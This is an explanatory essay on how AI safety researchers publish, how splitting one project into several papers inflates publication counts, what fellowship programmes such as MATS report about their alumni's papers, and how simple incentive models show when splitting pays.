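# Publication counts and split papers in AI safety research

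## How AI safety findings are published, and what counts as splitting them

AI safety research studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or because the systems fail or pursue goals their makers never intended. Researchers work in universities, companies that build the systems, non-profit groups and fellowship programmes, which pay newcomers to do research under a mentor for weeks or months. Most report their findings in papers. Funders and programmes cannot observe how much a piece of research has reduced risk, so they often look at papers instead. Researchers who expect someone to count their papers therefore have a reason to get more papers out of the same work.

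Salami slicing is dividing one project's findings among several papers when a single paper would have served readers as well or better. It is part of a wider problem, publication-count inflation, in which the number of listed papers rises without a matching rise in findings. Neither is easy to spot from outside, because the ordinary ways of publishing in this field already let a single piece of work appear several times.

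### From forum post to conference paper

The quickest outlet is a forum post. Much of the field's informal discussion takes place on LessWrong, a public forum, and on the AI Alignment Forum, a narrower site run by the same team. Anyone with an account can post. According to the AI Alignment Forum's *Note! This is how submissions work for non-members*, an outsider's post appears on LessWrong at once, and the forum decides within three days whether to show it on the narrower site too. Members skip that step. There are about 50 to 100 of them, according to an older guide, the AI Alignment Forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* The only other checking is what readers choose to do in the comments.

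A preprint is a paper that its authors post publicly, usually on the server arXiv, without peer review (assessment by other researchers in the field). Volunteer moderators at arXiv check whether a submission is on topic, has the form of a research article and contains some original substance, but not whether its results are right. They can reject course projects and research proposals. Papers appear within days. arXiv announces new ones from Sunday to Thursday, according to its help page *Availability of submissions*, and a paper on hold for further checks may take several days more, according to *Submission Status*. Survey articles and position papers in computer science are an exception because arXiv now requires proof that they have already passed peer review, The Decoder reported.

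The workshop paper comes next. A workshop is a one-day meeting attached to a conference, and the most important machine learning conferences are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026*, by the NeurIPS workshop chairs Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues, describes workshops as informal places to discuss work in progress. It asks organisers to find enough reviewers for every paper to get three reviews, with nobody reviewing more than three papers. That is a respectable amount of checking in theory, but the reviewers have to work quickly. The suggested deadline for authors is 29 August, and every workshop must send its decisions by 29 September. ICML allowed three weeks in 2026, from 24 April to 15 May.

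A main-track paper, one that a conference accepts into its own proceedings, goes through much more review. At NeurIPS, authors anonymously submit up to nine pages of main text. Reviewers write assessments, the authors answer each one, and the reviewers then discuss the paper with an area chair, a more senior researcher who oversees a batch of submissions. Reviewers need not be senior. ICML asks for research experience equal to that of a second-year graduate student and two peer-reviewed papers as a primary author, and it aims to give each reviewer five or six submissions. For its 2026 conference, NeurIPS set the paper deadline for 6 May and decisions for 24 September, twenty weeks later. Authors whose paper is rejected can revise it and submit it to another conference, where the review process starts over.

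### One paper, three lines on a list

Most machine-learning workshops, including all NeurIPS workshops, are non-archival, meaning they present papers without publishing them in permanent proceedings. They work this way because conference main tracks refuse work that has already been published elsewhere. If a workshop paper counted as a publication, few authors would bring half-finished work, since they would lose the chance of a main-track paper later. Under both ICML and NeurIPS rules, presenting a paper at a workshop without published proceedings does not count as submitting it twice, and authors may also post preprints.

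One exception is BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models. Its *Call for Papers* offers an archival track whose accepted papers count as publications.

In 2026, a team with a finished paper on mechanistic interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a neural network) could post it on arXiv in the first days of May, submit it to the NeurIPS main track on 6 May, and submit it to an ICML workshop on 8 May. The workshop's organisers welcome papers under review at NeurIPS, and even papers that the ICML main conference has already accepted (*Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*, 2026). Workshop decisions were due on 12 June. If both venues accepted the paper, by the end of September the team would have the same work out as a preprint, a workshop paper and a main-track paper, without having broken any rule.

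It is reasonable to release the same work as a preprint, at a workshop and in a conference's main track. The preprint makes the result available early, the workshop puts it before people who know the subject, and the main track provides a fuller review. Conferences do set some limits. Zamzmi and colleagues say that work presented at the main NeurIPS conference should not also appear in a NeurIPS workshop, although a paper still awaiting its decision can be submitted to both. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) accepted such papers at NeurIPS the year before.

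If someone lists the three appearances as separate outputs and counts them, a reader who sees "three papers" will wrongly assume there were three pieces of research. Institutions do publish totals that combine categories. MCML (2026), a machine-learning research centre in Munich, announced 88 papers at ICML 2026, with 72 in the main track and 16 in workshops. The centre labels both parts, so the total need not mislead anyone, and it is not evidence that any work appears in both groups. But anyone who repeats only the total leaves out the information readers need to check for overlap.

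### The least publishable unit

Scientists were complaining about split papers long before AI safety existed as a field. The "least publishable unit" is the smallest result that a journal will accept as a paper. People usually trace the phrase to William Broad's news article *The publishing game* (*Science*, 13 March 1981), though it may be older. Broad wrote about how long publication lists affected careers. *Publish and perish*, an article in the *Medical Journal of Australia*, retells his best-known example, in which Harvard promoted James Watson to associate professor on the strength of 18 publications, including the paper on the structure of DNA, while later candidates would need 50 or even 100.

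Eugene Garfield, who founded the first large index of scientific citations, wrote in *Opting Out of the Numbers Game* of "salami science", the slicing of a single project into its least publishable units. He blamed a long-standing pressure to publish in quantity. He listed salami science alongside two other habits, unwarranted co-authorship and repeated publication of the same work. The distinction is still useful because people continue to confuse the three.

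*Salami slicing*, a more recent entry by Elsherif, Ashcroft-Jones and colleagues in a glossary of research practices, describes authors who divide the data of a single study, often after the fact, to produce more manuscripts. According to the entry, the harm arises when they do not disclose the common source, because anyone who later pools the literature will treat the papers as independent confirmations. The same could easily happen in research on AI models. Three papers that test one model on one set of prompts look like three pieces of evidence for a claim, but a quirk of that model or those prompts could have produced all three results.

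Several related practices are wrongly called splitting. Duplicate publication means publishing the same content twice as though it were new each time, whereas a slice always adds something, if only a little. Neill, writing in the *Journal of Clinical Investigation*, also lists double publishing separately from the "minimal publishable unit". A preprint and the main-track paper developed from it are versions of one work, so they are neither duplicates nor slices, and the only possible fault is in how somebody lists them.

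Some papers are thin but complete, and report a small result because that is all the project produced. In *Guidance for ICLR 2026 Workshop Proposals*, ICLR's workshop chairs, Araujo, Dieng and colleagues, encourage every workshop to open a track for tiny or short papers. They suggest a simple idea with its evaluation, a modest but self-contained piece of theory, or a re-analysis of someone else's paper. A large number of such papers may still be a nuisance to readers, but it isn't evidence that anyone is splitting projects.

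Companion papers are openly linked papers from one project that each answer a different question. A team might publish a new dataset in one paper and a theory of why certain methods fail on it in another. They are the hardest to tell from slices because slices also share authors, have related titles and come out around the same time.

Conference officials add to the confusion by using similar terms for different conduct. *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, by the ICML programme chairs Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, defines "thinly sliced contributions" as a large number of submissions with small variations on the same theme, which is close to the traditional meaning. The NeurIPS handbook applies "thin slicing" to authors who submit two or more very similar papers in the hope that one is accepted, which is more like submitting one paper several times than dividing up findings.

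### Four ways to a higher count

Suppose two researchers spend six months on a probe, a small classifier meant to detect when a language model is lying from its internal activity. They have three findings: the probe works on familiar topics, it fails on unfamiliar ones, and more varied training examples partly fix that failure. They also ran a pilot experiment that produced no useful result and repeated another team's test. Without pressure to publish more papers, they would write one paper with the three findings and leave the rest unpublished.

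Two researchers can raise the publication count from their work on probes in four ways without learning anything more about probes. They can slice the work into one paper per finding. They can write a single paper but list its preprint, workshop and main-track versions separately. They can add two colleagues who did little of the work, so that four people list the paper instead of two. Or they can lower their standard for what merits a paper and publish each leftover result separately.

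| What the team does | Different papers | Lines on the lead researcher's list | Lines on all authors' lists, added up |
|---|---|---|---|
| One paper, listed once | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Slices it into one paper per finding | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Lists three versions separately | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Adds two authors | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Writes up both leftovers as well | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Does all of these at once | 5 | 15 | 60 |

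The last row is a limiting case, with five papers, three versions of each, and four authors. Its sixty lines represent the same six months of work as the two lines at the top, though main-track reviewers would surely reject something and lower the total.

A careful counter can correct part of this inflation without reading the papers. Merging the versions of each paper reduces the count from 60 to 20. Fractional counting, which divides the credit for a paper among its authors so that the shares sum to one, reduces it to 5. To get from five papers to the one that the team would otherwise have written, somebody has to read them and judge whether the three findings belonged together and whether the leftovers were worth publishing. The leftovers could well be worth publishing, since a note about a failed pilot may save another team a month.

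### Telling slices from companion papers

Four questions help with that judgement. The first is whether each paper answers a separate research question. In the invented project, "does the probe work?" and "does it still work on new topics?" are one question, because a reader who saw only the first answer would overestimate how well the probe works. The dataset and the theory paper mentioned above each clearly answer a separate question.

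Separate evidence also matters, though less strictly. Two papers can use the same experiments for different purposes, and discarding good data after one use would be wasteful. However, papers that share evidence cannot corroborate each other, and their authors should tell readers plainly about the overlap.

One test of a split is whether each paper cites the other and explains how they differ. ICML has a workable version for papers that the same authors submit at the same time. If a reader comparing the two papers read only the titles and abstracts and skimmed the sections, and would wonder how the papers differ or what one adds to the other, each must cite and discuss the other. Failing this test is a bad sign, because researchers who write true companion papers have good reason to point readers from one to the other. But a split can pass and still not be worthwhile, since an author can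 honestly cross-reference three slices of the same work.

The last question is whether a reader needs both papers. If nobody can make proper use of one without the other, they should have been one paper. If a dataset specialist needs only the first and a theorist needs only the second, the split has saved both of them time. This question is the closest to the definition of salami slicing, which depends on what serves readers, so it should probably count most when the four answers disagree.

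Splitting can be legitimate for other reasons. Nine pages may be too few to present three findings with proper evidence, or one result may be ready, and useful to other people, half a year before the next. A count of papers doesn't show these reasons. Budd and Stewart (2015), in *Is there such a thing as "Least Publishable Unit"?*, tried to study splitting quantitatively. They took three months of two leading medical journals, picked out the work funded by the US National Institutes of Health, and searched a database for everything else the same researchers had published under the same grant. Each researcher had several papers from a single grant. But a grant can pay for several real questions, so either heavy slicing or a productive laboratory could explain the finding.

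A publication count can't show whether five papers from one fellowship project are slices of a single study or one good paper with four legitimate accompanying notes. Evidence about motive has to come mainly from the researchers themselves. *'Salami slicing' helps careers but harms science* (Collyer, 2019) draws on interviews with senior academics and reports that even successful ones had come to question research decisions they made under a system that rewarded quantity.

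## What funders and fellowship programmes count

The strength of the incentive to split papers depends on who counts a researcher's papers and what they use the count to decide. Fellowship programmes advertise paper totals, and at least one has scored applicants on their past publications. It is much less clear whether funders decide grants this way. There is no known public record of a funder in this field making or refusing a grant because of a paper count, and the refusal described below was for a different reason.

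### Totals in advertisements

The longest series of figures comes from MATS, a fellowship in Berkeley and London that lasts 10 to 12 weeks and funds many of its fellows for another 6 to 12 months. Its calls for applications and its job advertisement *Recruiting Lead* list what earlier fellows have produced.

| Where the totals appeared | People trained | Papers | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, call for cohort 9.0 | 450+ | 115+ | 5,200+ |
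| MATS, call for summer 2026 | 446 | 150+ | 7,400+ |
| MATS, *Recruiting Lead* | 527 | 170+ | 9,500+ |
| MATS, call for autumn 2026 | 527 | 200+ | 12,300+ |
| MATS, call for winter 2027 | 631 | 215+ | 17,000+ |

The first two calls also included an h-index for MATS as a whole, which was 32 in the first and 37 in the second. An h-index of 37 means that 37 of the papers have at least 37 citations each. MATS left the h-index out of the newest call, which closed on 6 September 2026.

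These rows are not strictly comparable. The first counts only papers on arXiv, while the last two count "publications", which can include much more. MATS describes the same 200 items as "research papers" on an archived copy of its homepage. The newest call doesn't define the term, so it is unclear whether a forum post counts, or whether a workshop paper and the conference paper that grew out of it count as one publication or two. The number of people also falls slightly between the first two rows, presumably because MATS changed whom it included.

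There was about one paper for every three alumni both in the summer 2026 call, which closed in January, and in the call that closed in September. If fellows had increasingly split their work, that ratio should have risen, but eight months is a short time, and the later figure includes 185 new alumni who had hardly had time to publish, which pulls the ratio down. Citations rose by 38% between the last two rows while publications rose by less than 8%, because other researchers go on citing the older papers. A programme can therefore report fast-growing citations in a year when its fellows produce very little.

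Anthropic advertises its fellowship with the share of fellows who publish instead of a total. More than 200 people have taken part in the Anthropic Fellows programme since early 2025, and over 65% of them have published work from it. That is at least 130 people, but not necessarily 130 papers, since several fellows can share a paper and some may have published something else. Fellows spend four months on a project with the aim of producing "public outputs, like a paper".

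If a fellow splits one paper's worth of findings into three papers, the programme can add two to its total publication count, but the share of its fellows who have published stays the same because one paper was enough for that fellow to count. Adding a colleague to the author list can raise the share without changing the total. Splitting has less effect on citation counts and the h-index because somebody has to cite each piece, although pieces that cite one another will gain a few citations.

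Besides papers, programmes advertise the jobs their alumni get, so they can look successful without a long list of publications. LASR Labs, a London research programme, has told prospective applicants that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses, claims that a quarter of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months. MATS puts the share of its pre-2026 alumni working in the field at 75%, and Anthropic has hired over 35% of its past fellows.

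Fellows nevertheless hear early on that a paper is the expected result. In MATS's *Autumn 2026*, a group of mentors from Anthropic tells applicants that fellows often receive further funding to finish their project, "usually leading to a (co-)first author paper". When MATS advertised for research managers, who meet fellows every week, it listed "high-impact publications" and successful grant applications among the outcomes they would help fellows reach. These are reasonable promises to make to newcomers, but when several fellows work on one project and each hopes for a first-author paper, the mentor has a reason to plan several papers. Mentors can avoid the need for extra papers by naming several people as joint first authors, and the "(co-)" suggests that they do.

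Fellows have their own reasons to want papers. One former fellow told MATS in a 2024 survey that the skills and the workshop paper from the programme had led directly to a job in AI alignment. When MATS asked alumni in the third quarter of 2025 how the programme had helped them, 30 said it had strengthened their résumé and 32 named better research or technical skills. A paper is easy to add to a résumé, but the programme may have strengthened résumés in other ways too.

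### How long a cohort has had to publish

Some of the most detailed figures on what MATS fellows go on to publish come from MATS's review of its own admissions, dated 10 May 2026. The overview, MATS (2026), summarises the review's 31 analyses. The review is unsigned, but its author writes in the first person and worked with MATS's anonymised applicant records, so it was presumably someone inside MATS or close to it.

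MATS's analysis *Do application features predict post-program publications?* uses a 584-entry tracker of alumni's papers and citations. The analyst assigned alumni who had attended more than one cohort to their latest one.

| Cohort | Fellows | With at least one publication | Share | Median publications | Mean citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 26 | 14 | 54% | 1 | 41.7 |
| 5.1 | 25 | 19 | 76% | 1 | 45.9 |
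| 6.0 | 42 | 26 | 62% | 1 | 33.0 |
| 6.1 | 33 | 31 | 94% | 3 | 37.8 |
| 7.0 | 27 | 19 | 70% | 2 | 10.3 |
| 7.1 | 46 | 37 | 80% | 2 | 18.9 |
| 8.0 | 21 | 10 | 48% | 0 | 0.9 |
| 8.1 | 75 | 47 | 63% | 1 | 8.3 |
| 9.0 | 87 | 12 | 14% | 0 | 2.2 |

A second table in the same analysis gives 13 published fellows for cohort 9.0, not 12, which makes little difference.

The share of fellows with a publication fell from 31 of 33 in cohort 6.1 to 12 of 87 in cohort 9.0, mostly because the later cohort had had less time to publish. The analyst points out that fellows from cohort 9.0 had had about six months and those from 6.0 about two years. NeurIPS takes twenty weeks to reach a decision, so six months is barely enough for a fast team to get a paper through full review.

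The comparison has another problem besides time, because the cohorts ending in .1 appear to be the funded extensions of those ending in .0. If so, cohort 6.0 contains the people who left after the summer, and the 33 people in cohort 6.1 stayed on, with more money and more months to finish their papers. MATS had also selected those 33 a second time. In all four pairs, the extension group has the higher share. Cohort 9.0 has no extension group in the table, so its future extension fellows are still counted with everyone else.

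It is fairer to combine each pair, which puts the share of fellows with a publication at 65% for cohort 5, 76% for cohort 6, 77% for cohort 7, 59% for cohort 8 and 14% for cohort 9. These figures show no steady decline, because cohort 9 is too recent to judge and more fellows from cohort 8 may still publish.

The 2025 survey supports this reading. In the newer cohort, 8.1, 33% of survey respondents had published something, and the tracker later recorded 63% for the whole cohort. For the older cohort, 7.1, the figures were 75% and 80%. Only 18 and 20 people from these two cohorts responded, so the exact percentages are unreliable. But MATS warns that the survey attracts its more successful alumni, which should have made the early figure for 8.1 too high, not too low.

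Respondents to the same survey separately reported papers at top-tier conferences, and far fewer had one. Of the 12 respondents from cohort 6.1, 83% had published something and 50% had a top-tier conference paper. For cohort 7.1, the figures were 75% and 30%. A programme could truthfully advertise either number, but the higher one includes work that has had much less review, or possibly none.

### Publications as a test for applicants

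MATS reviewers scored applicants to cohorts 8.0 and 9.0 on "publication record", as well as on research independence, technical execution and motivation to work on AI safety. The analyst who reported these scores doesn't explain how reviewers arrived at the publication score, so it may reflect the venue and quality of papers as well as their number.

The analyst then tested how well a model could predict from application data whether a fellow would later publish. Given a random pair of fellows from the same cohort, one who published and one who did not, the model gave the higher score to the one who published between 72% and 78% of the time, depending on the cohort, compared with 50% by chance. In cohorts 8.0 and 9.0, the publication record score contributed most to the prediction. The analyst acknowledges that this is unsurprising, because people who have published before tend to publish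 again.

The result is also less reliable than it looks. The analyst tested each model on the same fellows whose data were used to build it, which overstates how well it predicts. One cohort had only 21 people, so its plausible range runs from 56%, barely better than chance, to 97%.

On this basis the review recommends keeping the publication record prompt for the autumn 2026 cohort, calling it the most consistent signal across cohorts. That claim seems too strong, because MATS had scored publication records in only two of the cohorts in the analysis. A related MATS analysis, *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, used ratings given during the programme by mentors, who knew their fellows' work far better than a reviewer reading an application could. It found that nothing in the application was a strong predictor of those ratings in all three of the cohorts it covered. Application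 data as a whole explained 8% of the variation in ratings in cohort 7.0, 34% in 8.0 and 26% in 9.0.

Mentors rated fellows on knowledge of their subject, how well they carried out research, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its aims, but not on their papers. The main findings listed in the overview don't cover whether the fellows whom mentors rated highly went on to publish more. That comparison would show whether a publication count gives funders any information that mentors don't already have.

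MATS should worry about circularity in using publications both to select applicants and to track outcomes. If selectors favour applicants who have published, the programme will admit more people who publish, and its tracker will record more publications later. Both numbers can rise without anyone's research getting better. The same would happen if applicants had split their earlier papers, since a reviewer with hundreds of applications is unlikely to check whether three papers share one set of experiments. The analyst does warn that publication is a narrow outcome that misses other kinds of impact.

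But the score seems to be one consideration among many. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort. In the experimental research track, MATS ranked applicants by a formula that gave 50% of the weight to research skills, 35% to technical execution and 15% to soft skills. The formula had no separate term for publications, although a grader may well look at them when judging research skills. The top 600 or so then applied to individual mentors, who made their own rankings, and MATS made about 120 offers.

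Neither programme requires publications, though applicants may still feel some pressure to publish before applying. Anthropic tells applicants to its fellowship that they do not need published papers and that it cares more about research ability than credentials. MATS accepts people with no previous experience in AI safety.

MATS also chooses the mentors, who decide what fellows work on, and it describes mentor selection as one of its most consequential decisions. The person responsible weighs "evidence from past cohorts", according to MATS's *(Senior) Program Manager, Mentor Selection*. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, has said that this includes how earlier fellows fared. If earlier fellows' publications are part of that evidence, mentors have their own reason to want several papers from a project, but MATS has not said how much weight publications carry.

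### Would the papers have appeared anyway?

A programme's achievement is its counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the programme. Even an honest count of separate, worthwhile papers doesn't measure this, because it includes any paper that a fellow would have written at home anyway.

In 2026 an evaluation specialist with no ties to the field reviewed what 17 AI safety talent programmes, including MATS, LASR Labs, SPAR, Apart Research and the Anthropic Fellows, publish about their own results. None had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group, and none had fixed its measures of success before a cohort began. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, and only one gave the full cost of each outcome. Every programme that discussed its counterfactual effect relied solely on what its participants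 said.

MATS was one of the two that gave a response rate. In its 2024 survey, 72 alumni of its first four programmes replied, or 46% of those eligible. Of these, 68% had published alignment research during or since the programme, and 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. MATS had brought publication forward by more than six months for 10%, and by between one and six months for 14%, according to their replies. Only 8% said it had made the publication much better.

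Kidd cited the 78% figure when he replied to the criticism. MATS describes it as a share of all respondents, but fewer than 78% of them had published anything, so it presumably refers to those who had. It combines "possibly" and "probably", which are very different answers. The most common kind of publication in the survey was a LessWrong post, so the figure gives little indication of how many conference papers MATS has caused. The people who did not reply may also have had less to report.

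In the same survey, however, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. People that keen might well have found another way to do the work, so MATS may partly be measuring how well it picks determined people.

Kidd replied more broadly that MATS exists to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and that it does not need to be the only reason they end up there. He also argued that the most important results can take 6 to 18 months to appear, and that easily measured substitutes for reduced risk might mislead. This last point is a good one, and it applies to papers too. MATS puts its own publication total in every call for applications, which makes the defence odd, but a figure can be acceptable in an advertisement and still be a poor guide to where money should go.

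Programmes could cheaply learn more about their effect by comparing applicants who scored just above the acceptance line with the many who scored just below it. The two groups should be very similar, so if the accepted group does much better afterwards, the programme probably made the difference. The evaluator proposed checking mainly whether people worked full time on AI safety 18 months after the decision, with publications as a secondary outcome. Most cohorts are too small for this comparison on their own, so programmes would have to pool their data.

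Critics of the idea replied that a programme may exist mainly for its three best participants, and comparing borderline applicants reveals nothing about them. Counting publications without reading them would also be risky, because fellows who learned to divide a project into three papers would appear to have gained more from the programme than rejected applicants who put everything into one.

### What funders have said about their decisions

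Funders could make these comparisons a condition of support, and they may know more than they publish. According to Kidd, Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, has made several detailed investigations of MATS and released none of them. Outsiders therefore can't check whether it counted papers, read them, or ignored them. In a review of a separate scheme for careers programmes, Coefficient Giving said that applicants track their results in widely varying ways, and that it may help set clearer standards.

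One refusal does have a public explanation. AI Safety Camp is an online, part-time programme in which volunteers join projects proposed by research leads. In January 2024 its organisers said that they had run out of money and that the current camp, with 130 participants on 26 projects, might be the last. They needed $28,000 to keep a minimal version going.

Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, replied that funders might have had a good reason to say no, citing the camp's publication list among other things. All but two of the papers dated from 2021 or earlier. Of the two newer papers, one appeared in what he called a second-tier journal and the other at a NeurIPS workshop. He thought this was poor output, given that the previous camp had 52 participants.

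The replies show that a short list of papers proves little. A former participant who had given AI Safety Camp €5,000 pointed out that the list held only eight papers going back to the first camp in 2018, so two in the last couple of years was not much of a decline. They also doubted that the rate of papers tracked the quality of any AI safety organisation. Linda Linsefors, one of the camp's organisers, said that the list covered only papers that came directly from camp projects, whereas most of the camp's value lay in what participants learned and did later. She gave the example of Marius Hobbhahn, an alumnus who went on to run Apollo Research and had many publications that were not on the list.

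Her co-organiser, Remmelt Ellen, added that they had never asked participants to aim for selective journals or conferences, but he would still have treated a sharp fall in papers, grants and jobs from one camp to the next as a warning sign. Treating a publication count as a reason to look more closely, alongside other evidence, is probably the most sensible use anyone in the dispute found for it.

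The organisers had commissioned an assessment from Arb Research, a consultancy, which estimated that the camp produced one new AI safety researcher for every $12,000 to $30,000. Kwa argued that a count of new researchers is also the wrong measure, because a few researchers account for most of the impact in the field. He would have preferred to assess the total value of the research that alumni went on to do, but said he did not have the time. People often fall back on counting for this reason, since reading everything takes weeks.

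The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to small projects and individuals, had considered the camp and turned it down. Oliver Habryka, who assessed the application, explained in the same discussion that he found almost none of the research leads or their plans for the next camp exciting. He considered funding only the teams he liked, but there were too few. He still thought well of the fund's earlier grants to the camp, but the research leads seemed to him markedly worse than in earlier years, so he was unwilling to rely on the camp's record.

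Habryka judged the people and the plans, and did not mention the number of papers. He deliberately gave less weight to past results because the programme had changed, so a longer publication list would probably not have persuaded him. The camp survived anyway, and its organisers were later raising money for an eleventh edition.

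## When splitting a project into several papers pays

Splitting a project gives the researcher a longer publication list, but it usually makes each paper weaker. It also takes extra time, because every paper needs its own introduction, figures and submission. Simple algebra shows when splitting is worthwhile for someone who expects evaluators to count papers.

### Papers per week

Suppose a project takes R weeks of research and each write-up takes another w weeks. The researcher divides the findings among k papers, and each paper has a probability p_k of acceptance at a conference. This probability normally falls as k rises, because there is less in each paper. A single paper brings p_1/(R+w) expected acceptances per week, and k papers bring k·p_k/(R+kw). If evaluators count accepted papers, splitting pays whenever

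k·p_k/(R+kw) > p_1/(R+w)

In this hypothetical example, the research takes 20 weeks and each write-up takes 2. One full paper has a 60% chance of acceptance, while three thinner papers have a 35% chance each. Splitting raises the expected number of acceptances from 0.6 to 1.05 and the total time from 22 weeks to 26, which works out to about 1.5 times as many accepted papers per week. Preprints don't need to pass peer review, so the researcher who splits posts about 2.5 times as many of them per week.

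Over a year, a researcher who writes one paper per project would finish about 2.4 projects and have 1.4 papers accepted. A researcher who splits each project into several papers would finish 2 projects, post 6 preprints and have 2.1 papers accepted. By accepted papers, the second researcher looks 50% more productive, but has produced about 15% fewer findings.

Three papers beat one unless splitting cuts the chance of acceptance from 60% to below about 24%, the break-even value of p_3. If every rejected paper is resubmitted once with the same odds, 84% of the full papers and 58% of the thin ones eventually get in, and splitting's advantage per week grows from 1.5 to about 1.7, ignoring time spent on revisions.

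### Short projects and cheap writing

The condition for splitting to pay can also take this form:

p_k > (p_1/k) × [1 + (k−1)·w/(R+w)]

The fraction w/(R+w) is the share of time on a single-paper project that goes into writing. If it is close to zero, splitting the project into three papers is worthwhile as long as each has at least a third of the full paper's chance of acceptance. If writing takes up nearly all the time, each of the three needs almost the same chance as the full paper.

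| Research (weeks) | Each write-up (weeks) | Break-even p_3 | Accepted papers per week, three papers relative to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 0.24 | 1.5 times |
| 4 | 2 | 0.33 | 1.05 times |
| 20 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 1.7 times |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.22 | 1.6 times |

If each write-up takes two weeks, splitting a four-week project has almost no benefit. If a write-up takes only a day, splitting the same project helps about as much as splitting a long one. Faster writing therefore increases the benefit of splitting more for short projects than for long ones.

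Fellowships also have an end date. In a 12-week fellowship, one two-week write-up leaves 10 weeks for research and three leave 6, which is a strong reason to write one paper. If each write-up took a day, the fellow would have more than 11 weeks for research whether they wrote one paper or three. Extra papers also take no time from the fellowship's research if fellows write them after the programme ends, in a funded extension or in their own evenings.

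The model probably overstates the extra writing time that splitting requires, because it assumes that a thin paper takes as long to write as a full one. A postdoc interviewed for *Insights into the effects of indicators on knowledge production in Astronomy* (2018) called spending less time on each paper a "bonus" of writing shorter ones. If three short write-ups take no longer in total than one long one, the break-even p_3 falls to 0.2 however long the research takes.

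### Changing the scoring rule

The gain from splitting depends heavily on what evaluators reward. The next table uses the 20-week project again, on the assumption that each thin paper has a third of the project's value and that reviewers decide on each one independently.

| What evaluators reward | Three papers relative to one |
|---|---|
| Preprints per week | 2.5 times |
| Accepted papers per week | 1.5 times |
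| Having at least one accepted paper from the project | 1.2 times |
| Value of the best accepted paper from the project | 0.4 times |
| Citations per week, if the three papers share what one would have received | 0.85 times |
| Citations per week, if everyone who would have cited the one cites all three | 2.5 times |
| Findings per week, as judged by experts who read everything | 0.85 times |

Splitting brings no gain when people are judged by their best paper or when experts read their work. In the second case, the researcher who splits loses the four weeks spent on extra writing. Splitting still helps when evaluators ask only whether someone has an accepted paper, because at least one acceptance is more likely with three submissions than with one. This advantage is probably smaller than the table suggests, because a flaw in the shared experiments could get all three papers rejected.

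Splitting a project into several papers could raise or lower its total citations, and the best direct evidence suggests that it raises them. Bornmann and Daniel (2007), in *Multiple publication on a single research study*, studied 96 applicants for a biomedical research fellowship, who had published between 1 and 16 articles from their doctoral projects, with a median of 3. Projects with more articles collected more citations in total, and the increase per article was larger when the articles were long. Splitting may not have caused the extra citations, since a richer project would produce both more articles and more interest. Still, the study gives researchers little reason to expect fewer citations from splitting, at least if each paper is substantial.

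The h-index is harder to raise by splitting. *Modeling Collaboration in Academia* (Ma, Muthukrishnan and colleagues, 2014) models a researcher with an h-index of h who has h+1 units of effort each year. Each paper receives as many citations as the units put into it. A researcher with an h-index of 4 therefore has five units, which can produce one paper with five citations that counts towards an h-index of 5. If the researcher splits the work into two papers with three and two citations, neither counts. In this model, the best plan for someone working alone is to write one paper a year.

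That result depends on citations dividing in proportion to effort, which Bornmann and Daniel's finding gives some reason to doubt. Ma and colleagues checked the assumption against a database of about two million computer science publications, and it fitted the typical paper reasonably well. In their model, researchers also benefit from co-authorship, another way to lengthen a publication list. Two equal researchers who put all their effort into one joint paper a year raise their h-indices much faster than either could alone, because both get full credit for the paper. An evaluator who switches from counting papers to using the h-index may therefore see less slicing and more co-authorship.

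Evaluators who lack the time to read everything can ask for a few selected papers. In 2015, senior scientists convened by the US National Academy of Sciences recommended that universities judge candidates on "a select set of work", according to *Assessing scientists for hiring, promotion, and tenure*. Britain's national research assessment has tried a limit of five items per person over six years. Under that limit, a researcher with about one good paper a year is worth more to a department than one with many poor ones, as *Double blind vs. open review* (2020) points out.

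The limit has to be a maximum, though, not a quota. *Throwing Out the Baby with the Bathwater* (2015) argues that the British assessment led researchers to break large projects into "bite-size" pieces because it expected several top-quality papers from each person. Someone who needs four papers and has finished two projects can make up the difference by splitting them.

### Rewarding the part that funders can measure

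Splitting is one case of a problem economists have studied in ordinary jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked how an employer should pay someone with several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. One of their examples is the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

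Holmstrom and Milgrom's simplest proof concerns a homeowner who hires a building contractor. The contractor divides attention between finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and things like care over details, which the homeowner can't. The homeowner offers a fixed sum plus a bonus for measured performance. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the job is worthless if the contractor gives no attention to the unmeasured part, and that an hour of work is equally tiring on either task. They also assume that the contractor is content to do a certain amount of work without a bonus.

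With no bonus, the contractor doesn't mind how those hours are divided and can follow the homeowner's wishes. With any bonus for punctuality, an hour spent finishing on time earns more than an hour spent on details. The contractor then spends all the hours on punctuality, the measured task, and the job becomes worthless. Penalizing measured performance fails too, because the contractor then abandons that task. The best contract is therefore a fixed wage, even for a contractor who doesn't mind risk.

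A research funder can count papers, but it is much harder to measure whether a researcher chose an important question and checked the answer carefully. In the illustrative project, the researcher who splits the project spends four extra weeks on writing, time that could have gone into the next project.

A small reward doesn't make researchers move all their attention to the rewarded task, and writing can improve the research itself by exposing gaps in an argument. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the case for rewarding a measured task is stronger when work on it makes the unmeasured task easier. A modest reward for finishing a paper could therefore help newcomers who would otherwise start five projects and complete none. Rewarding the second and third papers from the same project is much harder to justify.

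A fellowship programme can't remove the incentive to split projects by paying a fixed stipend, because much of the reward for papers comes later, from employers and other programmes. But Holmstrom and Milgrom note that manufacturers who pay by the piece often also monitor quality carefully. A programme could do the same by having mentors read what fellows publish.

### How habits spread without anyone planning it

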